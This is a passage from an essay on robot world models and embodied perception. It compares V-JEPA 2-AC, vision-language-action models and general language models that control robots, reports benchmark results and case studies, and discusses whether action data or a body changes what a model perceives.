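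The complete system, V-JEPA 2-AC, is an action-conditioned world model that plans much like the small model of Maes and colleagues. It evaluates 800 possible movements at a time and refines the best of them ten times, taking 16 seconds per choice.

Assran and colleagues tested it without further training on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million recorded robot movements and then on DROID. Each figure below is the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

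| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move a cup already in the hand | 15 | 75 |
| Move a box already in the hand | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10 | 65 |

The easiest way to grasp the cup was to put one finger inside it and close on the rim, so a small error made the gripper miss. In the pick-and-place tasks, the system received pictures of the grasp and of the object near its destination as well as the final goal, which helped. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts, so a difference of 15 points is only three attempts, but most of the gaps are much larger.

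The result supports the observation view in one respect: the system learned most of what it needed to know about how scenes look and change from film, and a few days' worth of robot data was enough to connect this with movement. But the comparison with Octo doesn't prove that the film made the difference, because Octo learned to copy the people steering the robots, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the results of movements and used those predictions to search for a good one. A model that predicts results can also learn from failed attempts, which DROID includes.

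Training on video and then on action data doesn't always work this well. The researchers also trained Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator that had already learned from 20 million hours of video, on the same robot data. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos reached the right position 80 per cent of the time but never picked up and placed anything. It also took four minutes to choose each movement, so a single attempt at pick-and-place lasted over an hour.

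### What the successors changed

*RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and replaces V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot data with a much larger mixture of demonstrations from several kinds of robot. It studies how the predictor improves with model size and the amount of robot data. Its results are not directly comparable with those of V-JEPA 2-AC because the training data differ so much.

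Meta's successor model, V-JEPA 2.1, did poorly in a test by a rival team. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) proposes a model that represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of patches. The model succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts at four kinds of task with a robot arm, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, which never placed an object correctly. The team was testing its own method, so the results may favour it. But when the researchers replaced only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor with one of their own, its success rate rose to 58.3 per cent. The embeddings learned from video evidently contained more of the information needed for these tasks than the original predictor could use.

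### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model produces a robot's next few movements directly, without a search, from one or more camera pictures, an instruction and often the current position of the robot's joints or hand. The usual training method is imitation, in which people operate the robot remotely and the network learns to output the movements they made. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes operators doing a task hundreds of times to teach a robot that one task.

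For the comparison with V-JEPA 2-AC, the researchers trained Octo on recordings from DROID. They gave it a stretch of video and, as the goal, a frame from up to 20 steps later, and it had to output the movements that led there. Every recording therefore supplies correct examples of reaching a goal, even if the operator was trying to do something else.

Many of these models start from a multimodal model that already handles pictures and text. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* presents the first Gemini Robotics model as Gemini 2.0 with physical movement added as a new form of output. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains one way to add it. Each action becomes a token, like a piece of a word or a patch of a picture. For a robot with one arm, the token holds up to 19 numbers:

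- 9 for how the head camera has moved since the last frame (3 for the shift and 6 for the turn)
- 9 for how the hand has moved
- 1 for how far the gripper is open

A car needs only the first nine numbers in the list. The list for a person filmed with a head camera is longer because it includes both wrists and the fingertips. Each kind of body has its own small matrix that converts its list into an embedding of standard length, which a shared network then processes. Films of a person lifting a cup and of a gripper lifting one can therefore train the same weights.

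In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls Google's newest model, released on 10 November 2026, the company's most capable of this type. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, Google evaluated it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and found success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline's. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the order the line needed, with 96 per cent success, though Google did not say how many attempts that figure covers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands while another model kept track of the workflow.

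### Does action data change what a model perceives?

All these scores measure how well a robot performs tasks. They don't show whether training on action also makes a model better at interpreting pictures and film, as the action view would suggest. V-JEPA 2 can't show this, because the researchers froze its encoder before training on robot data. The robot training therefore had no effect on its scores for recognising and anticipating actions.

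*Cosmos 3* has a similar limitation. Its largest version scored 57.8 on questions about robotics, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.2. But it uses one set of weights to process the tokens for understanding pictures and answering questions, and another for the action tokens. Although the two sets exchange information, the action data may not have contributed to the score.

Small models that learn everything together come closer, because actions can shape their embeddings. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added two training requirements to a model like that of Maes and colleagues. The network had to infer which action came between two successive embeddings, and its embeddings had to agree with the robot's actual position and motion. The model succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts to push a block into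 place and 87 per cent of attempts to move a cube. Removing the second requirement lowered success on all four test tasks.

*Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains the network to recover the action from the difference between two embeddings. It beat the strongest alternative by about 15 percentage points on the cube task and the model of Maes and colleagues by 4.5 points on the block task. The gain was small on a simple reaching task, where an existing method already did well.

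So an embedding that has to account for actions is more useful for planning them. Both studies tested only control tasks, so they don't show whether it is more useful for anything else. They also didn't compare training with and without actions, because the original models already received the action as an input. Both studies changed the training so that the network also had to recover the action.

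A model may learn some of what a robot needs without action data. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study that used probes on video models. The study found that training the models to predict what comes next, rather than to reconstruct the input, makes their internal representations informative about actions. A network trained to predict video might therefore learn what moves and how, leaving robot data to add little beyond which commands produce those movements.

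A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train two unfrozen copies of the V-JEPA 2 encoder on DROID, one with the true actions and the other with actions shuffled between clips, so that both received the same video and the same amount of action data. If the first copy then did better on videos of impossible events, or on judging which of two cups is heavier from the way someone lifts them, the action data would have improved its perception. If the two copies did equally well, the benefit of action data would lie in control.

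### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models offer a contrasting case because they can now operate robots without robot training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. As coding agents, the models wrote and ran programs to move the robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

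GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model always walked the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

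The practice attempts didn't change the models' weights. The models kept whatever they learned about the robot's hands in text and code files, and each new attempt started with a copy of those files. This is closer to a person reading their own notes than to a kitten learning to place its feet.

Results on real robots are similar. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot, and it unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one ranking, in which language models take the first two places, ahead of every model designed for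 robots.

How much a model has to do itself varies a great deal between such tests.

| System | What the model sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in a two-wheeled robot | "Advance" or "reverse" for some seconds, or "rotate" by some degrees | One still picture after each movement |
| GPT Astra in the HomeBody humanoid | Calls to ready-made skills such as walking to a place or opening a drawer | Pictures and the outcome of each skill |
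| V-JEPA 2-AC | A change in the hand's position, angle and grip | A picture and the hand's new position |

In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in and fetched medicine that was out of sight, using stored pictures of where things were. Its skills had their own fast controllers, so the language model never had to keep the robot upright.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. It concluded that models could not control humanoid robots without such a controller, though newer models were making real gains. Speed is one obstacle, because a humanoid has to correct its balance many times a second. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT site, notes that language models take a long time to think between commands.

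Images also matter when a model controls a robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test with a two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded at an object-selection task 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When Astra instead chose from a list of prepared movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time on an easier task.

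### A penguin that left the picture

The smallest of these studies reveals the most about perception because it records the model's stated reasons at each step. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 control a two-wheeled robot with a front camera and asked the model to find and touch a toy penguin. After each movement, the model received a new picture along with all the earlier pictures and its own earlier reasoning.

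In one run the penguin was slightly to the left when GPT-5.1 drove the robot forward for three seconds, or 60 centimetres, and the penguin disappeared from view. The model inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned 25 degrees that way, which brought it back into the picture. The geometry supports this inference. A toy 100 centimetres ahead and 20 to the left is 11 degrees off centre, and after the robot moves forward 60 centimetres, the toy is 27 degrees off centre.

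This is a sensorimotor contingency, and GPT-5.1 used it correctly but clumsily. A person would turn to face the penguin and then drive. GPT-5.1 kept driving forward with the penguin off centre and correcting afterwards, so it approached in a spiral. Later in the same run it lost sight of the penguin again, noticed a different one far away on the right and headed for that one. In another run it rammed the penguin, backed away to check whether it had fallen, found it still standing and rammed it again.

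The model touched the penguin in four of five attempts. It failed once, when the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no touch sensor to detect. Asked to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five attempts and partly succeeded in one. Spinelli and Martins take these results as a challenge to the idea that physical understanding requires a body. Ten attempts with one model, and no comparison with another, are weak evidence for such a broad claim. But they are evidence against the premise that only a system that has acted can know how its view will change when it moves, unless GPT-5.1's training included more relevant experience than Spinelli and Martins assume.

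That doubt is greater for newer models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for its skill at operating computers and showed it building three-dimensional models of a house and a car's transmission. The same model used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture after five tries. A model that has practised on design software has probably acted on things with shape and depth, if only on a screen. Astra's success with robots is evidence that a physical body isn't necessary, but it fits both the interaction view and the observation view.

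### A standard of its own, or one more input?

Embodied reference requires a system to use its body as a standard, not just move it. In principle, robot data can supply such a standard for size, even when the camera's focal length is unknown. If a robot's hand moves 10 centimetres sideways and its image shifts by 125 pixels, then each centimetre covers 12.5 pixels at that distance, and a cup beside the hand that is 100 pixels wide must be 8 centimetres wide.

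V-JEPA 2-AC receives the hand's position measured from the robot's base, so it has the numbers it needs to judge distance, but it does so only roughly. In one reaching task where the correct movement was 10 centimetres, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about 5 centimetres long. The robot still got within 4 centimetres of its targets because it took a new picture and planned again after every movement.

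The model also can't reliably locate its own body. Its commands use directions measured from the robot's base, but the base is often outside the picture, so the picture doesn't show whether a command will move the hand to the left or towards the camera. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. People can locate their own bodies without seeing them, as when they touch their nose with their eyes closed.

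Effort is missing more completely. Both V-JEPA 2-AC and *Cosmos 3* treat an action as the difference between two recorded positions. This captures what the hand did, which may differ from what the controller told it to do. If the controller tells a gripper to push a cup 10 centimetres but the cup is glued to the table, the gripper won't move and the training data will list the action as zero. A model trained on such records cannot learn from them that the gripper pushed and the cup resisted. An efference copy would preserve the difference between the command and the movement.

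Force sensors could fill the gap, but some engineers manage without them. The designer of the robot tests described in Scientific American had expected tasks like inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. A robot can evidently apply the right force without an internal state that represents effort, just as a viewer can tell how soft a sponge is from film of a hand squeezing it.

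The case for treating the body as one more input and output is strongest where a single model controls several bodies. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same trained weights controlled a humanoid with two different kinds of hand, and also a pair of table-mounted arms. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, adapts to a completely new body with a few hours of data. Language models need even less data, and a program can supply the measurements that a body would provide. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes tools that give a model distances and possible grips on request. With these tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 77.8 per cent of tasks on one benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra working from ordinary colour pictures reached 61.1 per cent.

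People adjust to prisms, stilts and unfamiliar cars within hours or days and still judge things by the body they have at the time, so fast adaptation alone doesn't answer the question. The difference is that a person's adjustment can also change how they perceive things, as it did for the people in virtual reality who felt that their body was large.

The same question can be tested in a robot model. Researchers could train one set of weights to control two arms, with reaches of 60 and 90 centimetres, without giving it either number. They could then show it a photograph of a cup 75 centimetres away and ask whether the cup is within reach. A model that judges distance by its own reach would answer no when controlling the short arm and yes when controlling the long one. Its description of the photograph should also differ in other ways, for example by including a plan to push a chair aside with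 one arm but not the other. If its answers about pictures stay the same whichever arm it controls, the arm is only a device that the model can operate.
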